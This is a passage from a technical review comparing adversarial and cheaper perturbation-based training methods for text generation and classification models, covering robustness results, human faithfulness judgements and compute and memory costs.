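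Wu and colleagues report that many of AdvSeq's gains over every baseline are statistically significant, including those in QuestEval, PARENT and the perplexity of good replies. But they give one score per method, and a significance test over examples from a single training run does not measure how much the score would vary between runs. All the results come from one pretrained model, BART.

AdvGen's gains on clean text are larger. Average BLEU across five Chinese-English test sets rose from 42.7 to 45.0. English-German BLEU rose from 27.30 to 28.34 for a standard Transformer and from 28.40 to 30.01 for a larger one. Back-translating 1.2 million additional English sentences gave a Chinese-English average of 44.9, so AdvGen achieved about as much without the extra data. Combining AdvGen with back-translation raised the average to 46.5, which suggests that they help in partly different ways.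 But none of these translation models was pretrained, so BART may have had less room to improve.

### Human judgements

The human evaluation matters a great deal because the automatic scores conflict. Two trained annotators compared outputs with those of standard BART on 100 examples from XSum and 100 from WIKIPERSON. The inputs were ordinary, so this evaluation measures quality, not robustness. Aug-plan, one of the comparison methods, gives the model extra information about the people and things in a table.

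| Dataset and method | More faithful | Tied | Less faithful | More informative | Tied | Less informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, SSTIA | 20.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% | 23.5% | 52.0% | 24.5% |
| XSum, CLIFF | 16.0% | 59.0% | 25.0% | 25.5% | 52.0% | 22.5% |
| XSum, AdvSeq | 27.0% | 53.5% | 19.5% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| WIKIPERSON, SSTIA | 25.0% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 21.0% | 64.0% | 15.0% |
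| WIKIPERSON, Aug-plan | 10.5% | 22.0% | 67.5% | 18.0% | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| WIKIPERSON, AdvSeq | 40.0% | 41.0% | 19.0% | 31.5% | 52.5% | 16.0% |

AdvSeq has the best balance of wins and losses on both datasets, and the result is convincing for the faithfulness of the biographies. If the two annotators' judgments of each text are counted as one, AdvSeq won about 40 of these comparisons and lost 19. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. For the XSum summaries, it won about 27 and lost about 20, and the corresponding chance is about a third. The annotators agreed only moderately on the biographies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for faithfulness and 0.49 for informativeness, compared with 0.63 and 0.60 on XSum.

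Aug-plan scores slightly higher than standard BART on PARENT (56.75 against 56.40), yet the annotators found Aug-plan's biographies less faithful in two thirds of cases. Differences of a few tenths of a point in PARENT therefore mean little. AdvSeq's gain of 0.93 is larger, and the annotators' judgments agreed with it.

### Do perturbed embeddings protect against changed words?

In the AdvGen experiments, they gave almost no protection. Most other direct tests use classifiers, which have no decoder to carry a mistake from one word to the next.

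In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an encoder-only model, to classify film reviews. They compared several kinds of training under four word-replacement attacks. The attack success rates below are averages over these attacks, and lower is better. MR contains short reviews and IMDB long ones.

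| Training | MR accuracy | MR attack success | IMDB accuracy | IMDB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27% | 62.0% | 93.49% | 63.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings, ordinary loss | 86.59% | 60.5% | 93.80% | 66.2% |
| Perturbed embeddings, consistency loss | 86.49% | 61.5% | 93.24% | 71.4% |
| Words replaced by BERT-Attack | 84.61% | 56.1% | 92.63% | 52.6% |
| Back-translation | 84.96% | 56.5% | 93.44% | 41.6% |

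Training on perturbed embeddings mostly improved accuracy on ordinary reviews but gave little or no protection against changed words. On IMDB, the version with a consistency loss, which is the closest to AdvGrad, made the attacks more successful. Training on replaced words improved robustness but lowered accuracy. Paraphrases from back-translation gave the best protection on IMDB, with almost no loss of accuracy.

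The results behind these averages differ greatly between attacks. On IMDB, training with perturbed embeddings and the ordinary loss raised the success rate of TextFooler, which works much like Wu and colleagues' test attack, from 80.6% to 94.7%. The same training lowered the success rate of A2T, which uses gradients to choose the words to replace, from 59.5% to 43.0%. Altinisik and colleagues limited their perturbations to a norm of 0.003, compared with 0.2 for AdvGrad. Larger perturbations might have protected BERT better, although the two models' embeddings may differ in scale.

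Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, allowed perturbations with a norm of up to 1 and found a small, unreliable benefit. Their models were also encoder-only. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, PGD training on embeddings raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 8.73%. Without an attack, both versions of BERT were over 90% accurate. Under TextBugger, which also misspells words, accuracy rose from 28.08% to 34.27%. On MR, the same training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 3.94% to 12.85%, but lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a newer encoder, from 9.94% to 5.35%.

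The most successful defence in their comparison divides the model's scores by a large number during training, before turning them into probabilities, and adjusts this number to the model's uncertainty. It uses no perturbations. With this defence, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler was 43.27%. Part of the gain may come from interference with TextFooler's search, which follows changes in the model's probabilities. Wang and Lin warn that badly calibrated probabilities can hide the best direction of search. They ran both attacks with default settings, so the result does not show what an attacker who corrected for the defence would achieve.

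### Longer attacks and other kinds of change

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, allowed the attacker many more rounds of edits, up to 512 per text. They tested models that score text, including reward models, which rate the answers of other language models. The reward models were built on Llama, a decoder-only model. An attack on them succeeded if it made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. The numbers in brackets below are the average rounds needed, counting a failed attack as 512. The last column is the share of cases in which adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised its score.

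| Training of the reward model | Simple letter and word edits | Swaps chosen by gradient | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Swaps chosen by gradient | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
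| Combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on perturbed embeddings made attacks take longer but rarely stopped them. Training on real swaps protected much better against other letter and word edits, but not against words that a language model proposed. Combining the two gave the best or equal best result in every column, which supports AdvSeq's use of more than one kind of sample.

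Tamber and colleagues also show that a defence can look stronger than it is when the attacker has few attempts. Wu and colleagues stopped their search at an edit distance of 30, enough to change only a few words, so a longer search might narrow the difference between AdvSeq and the other systems.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, give one reason perturbed embeddings fail to protect against misspellings. Deleting a letter can split a word into different tokens, which moves its representation far outside the small region the perturbations cover. They trained DeBERTa to classify the relation between two words, then tested it with swapped letters. Accuracy was 56.8% after ordinary training, 57.2% with perturbed embeddings, and 62.8% when the training also used single-character edits chosen using the gradient.

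These models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. The gains seem to depend on this choice. On a small set of customers' questions to a bank, perturbing the embeddings raised accuracy on clean text by 23.6 percentage points with LoRA but by only 1.3 points when all the parameters were trainable. AdvSeq fine-tunes all of BART, so the large gains with LoRA may not apply to it.

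Cohen and colleagues also tested text generation, but with decoder-only Llama models trained on only 200 examples. On SQuAD, ordinary LoRA training answered 58.9% of clean questions exactly right and 32.4% after word swaps. FreeLB lowered these results to 57.0% and 31.6%, and SMART lowered them to 52.6% and 28.4%. On TweetQA, which asks questions about social media posts, FreeLB raised the score for clean questions from 68.1 to 76.6, while SMART again lowered it. SMART's consistency loss is close to the one that made AdvGrad work on XSum, so this kind of loss does not help in every generation task. One likely difference is that these questions have fewer acceptable answers than a news article has acceptable summaries.

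The best results on both datasets came from rewritten inputs. GPT-5.2 rewrote each example in several ways, such as paraphrasing it or adding typos, and the smaller model trained on the version with the highest loss. SQuAD accuracy rose to 59.8% on clean questions and 35.1% after word swaps. GPT-5.2 is much stronger than the model being trained, so some of this gain may come from its skill at paraphrasing rather than from choosing the highest-loss version.

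*Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* studies encoder-decoders and reports a successful transfer of robustness from text to speech. The method first trains a speech translator to represent a spoken word and its written form similarly. It then inserts the embeddings of wrongly inflected written words into the representation of clean speech. The training loss rewards the reference translation and penalises any departure from the predictions on clean input. Across four language pairs, BLEU on attacked speech rose by more than 3 points on average. But the training and test examples came from the same inflection attack, a speech version of Morpheus, so the result does not show that robustness transfers to new kinds of error.

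### Following changes that matter

Robustness tests usually give a model a higher score when its output stays the same after its input changes. A model can also achieve this by relying less on its input, and a consistency loss on swaps that alter the facts would encourage that. FactCC and QuestEval offer some protection against this, but AdvGen's agreement score and Michel and colleagues' chrF scores do not, because both compare the new translation with an old one.

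A direct test would change a fact in the input and check that the output changes to match. This is easy for biographies generated from tables, where a reader can check whether the new date or name appears in the text. Wu and colleagues' examples happen to include two such changes, both to a month of birth. For the musician, AdvSeq correctly changed June to April and also used his new first name and band. For the diplomat, the attack changed October to June. BART copied the new month, but AdvSeq's published output gives his date of birth as "17 Jane 1844".

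## Compute, memory and cheaper alternatives

Wu and colleagues report that training BART with AdvSeq takes about 4 times as long per batch as standard fine-tuning and uses about 1.7 times as much GPU memory. Once trained, the model is the same size as an ordinary BART and generates text at the same speed.

### Where AdvSeq's time and memory go

According to Wu and colleagues, AdvSeq adds three forward passes and one backward pass to each training step. A forward pass computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass computes the gradients. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so a standard training step uses the compute of three forward passes. By that count, an AdvSeq step, with four forward and two backward passes, would use the compute of eight, about 2.7 times as much.

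The rest of the time comes from the size of the backward passes. AdvSeq's first backward pass runs through both the clean and the noisy predictions, and its second runs through the predictions for the AdvGrad pair and for the swapped article. Each does twice the work of a standard backward pass, which gives the reported factor of four:

$$\frac{4+2\times(2\times2)}{1+2}=\frac{12}{3}=4$$

The memory figure has a similar explanation. Part of the memory, $F$, holds the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, and its size is fixed. The rest, $A$, holds activations, the intermediate results that a backward pass needs from the forward pass. AdvSeq can discard the first two sets of activations after the first backward pass, so it never holds more than two. If standard fine-tuning uses one unit of memory, then

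$$F+A=1,\qquad F+2A=1.7,$$

so $A=0.7$ and $F=0.3$. About 30% of the original memory was therefore fixed. The saved gradient takes no extra space because the second gradient can simply be added to it.

A smaller batch reduces $A$ but not $F$. With half the batch, AdvSeq would need $0.3+2\times0.35=1.0$, the same as standard fine-tuning on the full batch. Adding up the gradients of two half batches before each update would then give practically the same training, so the extra memory is fairly easy to avoid, unlike the extra time.

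We can estimate roughly how much compute each part of AdvSeq needs by counting passes in the same way. AdvGrad on its own skips the swapped article, so it needs three forward and three backward passes. R3F, which compares clean predictions with predictions under random noise, needs two of each. The last two columns show how much each method improved ROUGE-L over standard fine-tuning in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

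| Training | Estimated time | Gain on XSum | Gain on CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1 | | |
| R3F | 2 | +0.36 | +0.21 |
| AdvGrad | 3 | +0.93 | +0.57 |
| AdvSeq | 4 | +0.81 | +1.00 |

The swapped words add a third to AdvGrad's training time on XSum without improving ROUGE-L, but they raise ROUGE-L by 0.43 points on CNN/DM. Wu and colleagues do not report how well the other methods do with as much computing time as AdvSeq, for example by training for longer or using a larger model.

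### AdvGen's 20%

Cheng and colleagues report a time overhead of at most 20% for AdvGen, but this figure covers only the function that generates the altered sentences. Training the translator on those sentences takes another forward and backward pass, and two language models are trained alongside it.

The 20% figure looks low even for generating the sentences. AdvGen needs a forward pass on the attacked source sentence and a backward pass through the decoder to choose replacements in the decoder input. Even if the backward pass skips parameter gradients, the two passes amount to about half of a standard training step. A complete AdvGen step should therefore take roughly 2.5 times as long as a standard one, not counting the language models.

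### Counting passes in other methods

The next table combines counts from Aghajanyan and colleagues and from Zuo and colleagues, whose ARCH method reuses old perturbations. $S$ is the number of gradient steps in each search for a perturbation, and $T_c$ is the number of epochs (passes through the training data) between searches. The last two columns count each backward pass as two forward passes and assume that ARCH runs a new search every 20 epochs.

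| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost with one step | Cost with three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| R3F | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ARCH | $2+(S-1)/T_c$ | $1+S/T_c$ | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| FreeLB | $1+S$ | $1+S$ | 6 | 12 |
| SMART | $1+S$ | $1+S$ | 6 | 12 |

These counts are useful for ranking the methods but probably too low for some of them. R3F's single backward pass runs through two sets of predictions, as AdvSeq's backward passes do, so its count should be about 6 instead of 4, which is twice the count for standard training. The count for SMART seems to leave out a forward pass. SMART needs one forward pass on the clean text, one for each step of the search, and one with the finished perturbation, for a total of $2+S$ forward passes.

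FreeLB fits the table if $S$ excludes its last search step, because FreeLB never trains on the perturbation from that step. With two rounds of gradients, FreeLB makes two forward and two backward passes, which is twice the compute of standard training. AdvSeq needs twice as much compute as FreeLB because it makes two sets of predictions in each round.

### Reusing perturbations

ARCH saves time by searching for a perturbation only once every several epochs and storing it for the epochs in between. In most epochs, it needs just the clean predictions and the predictions under the stored perturbation, like R3F. Whenever it searches again, it mixes the old perturbation with the new one:

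$$\delta_{\text{stored}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\delta_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\delta_{\text{new}}$$

Zuo and colleagues trained a large Transformer on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. Training took about 176 GPU hours with ARCH, 69% less than the 576 hours with SMART, and ARCH's BLEU score was 29.4 against SMART's 29.1. ARCH also scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than SMART on each of six smaller translation tasks.

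Outdated perturbations work better than fresh ones. Zuo and colleagues argue that this is because a model has trouble adapting when its perturbations keep changing, and they found that the size of the gradients varied less from batch to batch with ARCH. But perturbations can become too old, as BLEU was lower when ARCH refreshed them only every five epochs or not at all.

Removing the mixing step lowered BLEU by about 0.3 points, while raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 made no difference. Taken literally, $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps only 1% of the old perturbation. It is hard to see why such a small share would raise BLEU by 0.3 points, so this part of the evidence is weak.

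Storing the perturbations takes a lot of space, since each token needs a whole vector. Zuo and colleagues estimate about 100 GB for the 4.5 million sentence pairs. That seems low, because with 50 tokens per pair, 1,024 numbers per token and four bytes per number, the total would be about 920 GB.

ARCH therefore stores perturbations for only a fraction of the training examples and fills in the rest:

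1. Before training, it averages the word embeddings of each sentence to get one vector per sentence.
2. For every sentence without a stored perturbation, it finds the most similar sentences that will have one, using the cosine similarity of these vectors.
3. During training, it averages the neighbours' perturbations over all their words and adds the result to every word of the sentence.

When ARCH fills in a sentence's perturbation from its neighbours, it gives every word the same one, because the neighbours may have different lengths. This discards the information about which words matter most. The German-English model still did well when ARCH stored perturbations for only 1% of the examples, about 1,400 sentences. Choosing the neighbours at random lowered BLEU and made the results much less consistent, so the filled-in perturbations contain something useful about the sentence.

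ARCH would probably save less time when fine-tuning BART, because a few epochs leave little opportunity for reuse. It saved about 70% of the time over 150 epochs of translation training, but only about 50% when Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 10 epochs. The saving also depends on the number of search steps. By the published counts, ARCH needs 63% less computation than a three-step search but only 32% less than a one-step search, which is what AdvGrad uses.

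For AdvSeq, storing the swapped words would make more sense than storing embedding perturbations. A 400-token article takes up about 1.6 kilobytes as a list of token IDs, while a perturbation of all its embeddings takes up 1.6 megabytes. For the 204,000 training articles in XSum, the token IDs would take up about 0.3 GB and the perturbations more than 300 GB. Wu and colleagues did not try storing the swaps, so it is unclear how quickly they would stop being difficult for the model.

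### Random noise instead of a search

R3F removes the search altogether. Aghajanyan and colleagues began with SMART's loss, which penalises the largest change in the predictions that a small perturbation can cause, and replaced this worst case with a random draw:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R3F}}=\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+z)\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)\ \text{ or }\ z\sim\mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma)$$

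Here $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss, $f$ gives the model's predictions, and $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the same two-way divergence as in AdvSeq. The noise $z$ comes from a normal or uniform distribution.

Random noise does little to the NLL because its first-order effects largely cancel out. A consistency loss prevents this cancellation, since the divergence is never negative. For small noise, it is about $z^{\top}Fz$, where the matrix $F$ again describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. With normal noise, its average is

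$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^{\top}Fz\big]=\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the sensitivities over all directions. R3F therefore reduces a model's average sensitivity, whereas an adversarial search concentrates on the most sensitive direction.

How much a search adds over random perturbation depends on how uneven the sensitivities are. If there are two directions, with sensitivities of 9 and 1, a perturbation of length 1 in the worst direction gives a divergence of 9, and a random one of the same length gives 5 on average. If there are 1,000 directions, one with a sensitivity of 9 and the rest with a sensitivity of 1, the random average falls to about 1.01, while the worst case is still 9.

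Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned BART with R3F on three summarisation datasets: CNN/DM, Gigaword (news sentences and headlines) and Reddit TIFU (forum posts).

| Dataset | ROUGE-1, BART | ROUGE-1, with R3F | ROUGE-L, BART | ROUGE-L, with R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 44.16 | 44.38 | 40.90 | 41.17 |
| Gigaword | 39.29 | 40.45 | 35.65 | 36.56 |
| Reddit TIFU | 24.19 | 30.31 | 21.31 | 24.74 |

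The gain of 0.27 ROUGE-L points on CNN/DM is close to the 0.21 that Wu and colleagues found in their own R3F test. The much larger gain on Reddit is less certain. PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, scored 26.63 ROUGE-1 there without R3F, so the BART baseline may have been weak.

Aghajanyan and colleagues explain the gains mainly by arguing that ordinary fine-tuning damages what a model learned in pretraining, an effect they call representational collapse. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify film reviews, froze it, and trained a single new layer on top for each of six other tasks. On every task, R3F or its variant R4F did better than both standard fine-tuning and SMART. R4F also limits how strongly the final classification layer can amplify a change in its input. It doesn't apply to text generation, where they treat the final layer as having no weights of its own.

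R3F also did well in Zuo and colleagues' translation tests. The table shows the average BLEU score over six directions on their small datasets and the score on their larger English-German dataset.

| Training | Six small tasks | 4.5 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 33.25 | 28.4 |
| FreeLB | 33.87 | 29.0 |
| R3F | 34.03 | 29.0 |
| SMART | 34.17 | 29.1 |
| ARCH | 34.58 | 29.4 |

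R3F achieves about 85% of SMART's gain on the six small tasks without any search. Zuo and colleagues emphasise that it did worse than SMART in five of them, but the average difference is only 0.13 points. On Adversarial NLI, a set of entailment questions that people wrote to fool classifiers, both methods raised BERT's accuracy from 46.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 47.8%, averaged over the three rounds of development questions.

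The gap between R3F and AdvGrad on XSum was larger, but AdvGrad also has a second consistency loss. A fairer test would keep that loss but replace its adversarial perturbation with a fresh random one.

### Dropping and replacing words

The cheapest alternatives need neither a search nor a second set of predictions. Takase and Kiyono compared several of them with adversarial perturbations of the embeddings:

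- *Word dropout* replaces the embedding of each word with zeros, with a probability of 10%.
- *Random replacement* swaps a word for any word in the vocabulary, with equal probability.
- *Similar-word replacement* draws the new word $w$ with a probability proportional to $\exp\big(e(w)^{\top}e(x_i)\big)$, which favours words whose embeddings are similar to that of the original word $x_i$.
- *Scheduled sampling* replaces words in the decoder input with the model's own predictions, so that the decoder practises continuing from them.

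With the three replacement methods, the share of words left alone starts near 100% and falls to 90%, following the formula $k/(k+e^{t/k})$, where $t$ is the number of updates so far and $k$ is 1,000. It reaches 90% after about 4,700 of the 50,000 updates. Similar-word replacement can draw the original word again, so it changes fewer than 10% of the words.

Word dropout and the replacement methods train only on the perturbed sentences, using the negative log-likelihood of the reference translation. A training step therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, except in scheduled sampling, which must first run the decoder to get its predictions. Takase and Kiyono use a fast version that makes these predictions for all positions at once.

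The table gives BLEU scores for three amounts of training data. The first two are for translating English to German, averaged over seven years of news tests, and the third is for German to English. Training times are for the larger Transformer on 4.5 million pairs, relative to training without perturbations.

| Perturbation | Time | 4.5 million pairs | With 20 million back-translated pairs | 160,000 pairs |
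|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 26.88 | 29.02 | 35.22 |
| Word dropout | 1.0 | 27.52 | 29.78 | 35.64 |
| Random replacement | 1.0 | 27.57 | 29.73 | 35.53 |
| Similar-word replacement | 1.1 | 27.37 | 29.43 | 35.49 |
| Scheduled sampling | 1.2 | 26.99 | 29.19 | 35.49 |
| Adversarial | 3.0 | 27.34 | 29.43 | 36.09 |

On both large datasets, word dropout and random replacement scored better than adversarial perturbations and took a third of the time. Takase and Kiyono estimate that one adversarial run of the larger model cost about $1,800 on rented computers with eight V100 GPUs. At the measured speeds, a run with word dropout would have cost about $600. On the standard-size model, adversarial perturbations took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training and had the best score, but all the methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

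Adversarial perturbations were clearly better only on the small dataset, where each score is an average of three runs. Takase and Kiyono then gave the cheaper methods twice as many updates to make the training times about equal:

| Perturbation | Updates | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1× | 36.09 |
| Random replacement | 2× | 35.81 |
| Similar-word replacement | 2× | 35.96 |
| Word dropout | 2× | 36.06 |
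| Random replacement and word dropout | 2× | 36.20 |
| Similar-word replacement and word dropout | 2× | 36.22 |

With equal training time, adversarial perturbations lose their advantage. The combinations are slightly ahead, but the difference is so small that it may be due to chance. The comparison also lacks an ordinary model trained for twice as long, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional updates alone.

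### Do the cheap methods make a model more robust?

Takase and Kiyono's test with random words in the source sentences included the cheap methods too. These are the results for the larger model:

| Training | Clean | 1% replaced | 5% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.88 | 25.81 | 21.94 | 17.80 |
| Word dropout | 27.52 | 26.48 | 22.84 | 18.56 |
| Random replacement | 27.57 | 26.58 | 23.14 | 18.93 |
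| Adversarial | 27.34 | 26.32 | 22.43 | 18.08 |
| Similar-word replacement | 27.37 | 26.95 | 25.34 | 23.13 |
| Similar-word replacement and word dropout | 27.57 | 27.15 | 25.60 | 23.58 |

With 10% of the words replaced, similar-word replacement scores more than 5 points higher than adversarial perturbations. The test noise is random replacement, which is closer to what the replacement methods train on than to adversarial perturbations. This can't explain the whole gap, because training on random replacement matches the noise most closely and reached only 18.93. Takase and Kiyono do not explain why similar words helped so much more.

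A translation model can do well on this test mainly by ignoring words that don't fit. The test does not show how the model would handle a carefully chosen swap, such as "accident" for "injuries".

None of these translation models was pretrained, but Takase and Kiyono also ran an experiment on grammatical correction that is closer to BART's situation. They first trained a Transformer on sentences with artificial errors, then fine-tuned it on real corrections with each perturbation method. They measured performance with $F_{0.5}$, which weights the share of the model's corrections that are right more heavily than the share of errors it finds. On the main test set, the average score over five runs was 64.74 without perturbations, 65.47 with word dropout, 65.90 with adversarial perturbations, and 65.97 with word dropout and similar-word replacement together. Without word dropout, random replacement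 and similar-word replacement did not help on this test, but scheduled sampling raised the score to 65.18. The best of the methods that need less compute therefore matched the adversarial one after pretraining too, at least on ordinary input.

In summarisation, the adversarial method's loss exploded during training on two sets of news headlines, and restarting from several random seeds did not help. Takase and Kiyono decided that searching for better settings would take too much compute. Random replacement and word dropout trained normally on the Gigaword headlines and raised ROUGE-L from 36.21 to 36.93 and 36.59 respectively. AdvGrad trained successfully on two other summarisation datasets, so the failure is not inherent to perturbing embeddings for this task. Still, the compute needed for adversarial training can include many failed runs.

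Cheng and colleagues' results are less favourable to the low-compute methods. They compared AdvGen with word dropout and SwitchOut, which randomly replaces words in both the source and target sentences. The BLEU scores are averages over the five Chinese-English test sets.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 42.7 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.6 |
| Word dropout | 43.6 |
| SwitchOut | 43.9 |
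| AdvGen | 45.0 |

Word dropout does as well as perturbed embeddings here, as it did for Takase and Kiyono. But AdvGen's gain is about twice that of SwitchOut, which suggests that using the gradient and the context to choose replacement words can be worth some extra time. Part of the gain comes from training the language models, which added about half a point on the validation set. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal training time, and Takase and Kiyono did not test AdvGen, so it is unclear how much of AdvGen's advantage would remain in such a comparison.

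### Training only a few parameters

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces memory use by freezing most of the model. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues measured what adversarial training adds to four such methods. LoRA trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, and QLoRA does the same with the frozen weights stored at lower precision. BitFit trains only the model's bias terms, and Adapter inserts small trainable modules into each layer.

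The table gives the time in milliseconds for one training step on 32 short questions from bank customers, using an Nvidia H200 GPU. Cohen and colleagues tested perturbed embeddings, a mixture of perturbed embeddings and single-character edits, and texts that GPT-5.2 had rewritten in advance.

| Training | LoRA | QLoRA | BitFit | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 116 | 149 | 93 | 96 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 163 | 190 | 123 | 131 |
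| With character edits | 171 | 207 | 140 | 150 |
| Rewritten texts | 212 | 248 | 172 | 179 |

Perturbing the embeddings takes only 27% to 40% longer than ordinary training, even though it needs a second forward and backward pass, which should roughly double the time. Much of each step was probably spent on work that the method does not repeat, such as starting operations on the GPU and updating the parameters. If a second round of passes adds 40%, the first round also took about 40% of the original step, and the other 60% was overhead. Long news articles would keep the GPU busier, so the slowdown for a summariser would probably be closer to a factor of two.

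Cohen and colleagues' method raised peak memory only from 68.60 to 68.70 GiB. It uses the clean text only to compute the gradient for the embeddings, then updates the model on the perturbed text alone. It can therefore discard the first set of activations before creating the second, whereas AdvSeq holds both at once. However, the memory table omits the model's name, and 68.6 GiB is far more than a small classifier should need for 32 short questions. If the figure includes a large fixed amount of memory, it would hide a difference in activations.

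LoRA would help less with AdvSeq's memory use because most of that memory holds activations. Suppose the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's two running averages share the fixed 0.3 units equally. LoRA freezes nearly all the weights, which would reduce the 0.3 units to about 0.075. AdvSeq would then need $0.075+2\times0.7\approx1.5$ units instead of 1.7. Processing the AdvGrad pair and the swapped article one after the other would save more, as long as the clean and noisy predictions in the first loss were also processed separately.

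The table leaves out the compute used to generate the rewritten texts, because GPT-5.2 produced them before the timed training steps. Cohen and colleagues' question-answering experiments with rewritten texts each used only 200 training examples. For SQuAD, they generated five versions of each example once, or 1,000 texts. For TweetQA, they generated ten new versions of each example in each of 16 epochs, or 32,000 texts. Generating five versions of every XSum training article would produce about a million texts, and the smaller model would still have to compute its loss on all five versions of an article to find the hardest one.
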